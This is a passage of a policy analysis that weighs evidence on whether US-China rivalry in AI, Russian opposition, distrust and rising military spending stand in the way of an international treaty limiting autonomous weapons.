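There is moderate evidence that the United States sees restraint as losing the race, but weak evidence that other countries do. Horowitz's experiments show that rivals' autonomous weapons make Americans want their own, and Hegseth's claim that "speed wins" is hard to reconcile with limits. But American diplomats objected to a treaty before race talk was common and have not cited China in explaining their votes. Russia, the most determined opponent, would have reasons to oppose a treaty even if the United States and China were not rivals.

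There is also moderate evidence that officials who want limits have lost influence in Washington. The American position hardened after a new administration took office, even though the resolutions asked only for discussion and further drafting. Talk of a race and a general dislike of the UN both contributed, and interviews with the officials who drafted the votes could show which mattered more. For China, the evidence is mainly one conference participant's complaint that the American Action Plan had made it harder to argue for safety rules.

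There is little evidence that distrust is an obstacle to a ban. Governments rarely mention cheating in the statements above, and they have not yet reached the point of rejecting a detailed inspection plan. Verification is difficult mainly because a software update can remove human supervision, which would be a problem even between friendly countries. Export controls and talk of a race may make verification harder if states ever negotiate inspections.

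Increased spending is the best documented of the four effects, but its cause and its consequences for a treaty are less certain. Some of it, such as the Pentagon's Replicator program, clearly comes from rivalry with China, but the war in Ukraine would have pushed budgets up anyway. Each new program also gives generals, companies and members of Congress something to lose from a ban, and by 2028 this may matter more than anything leaders say about a race.
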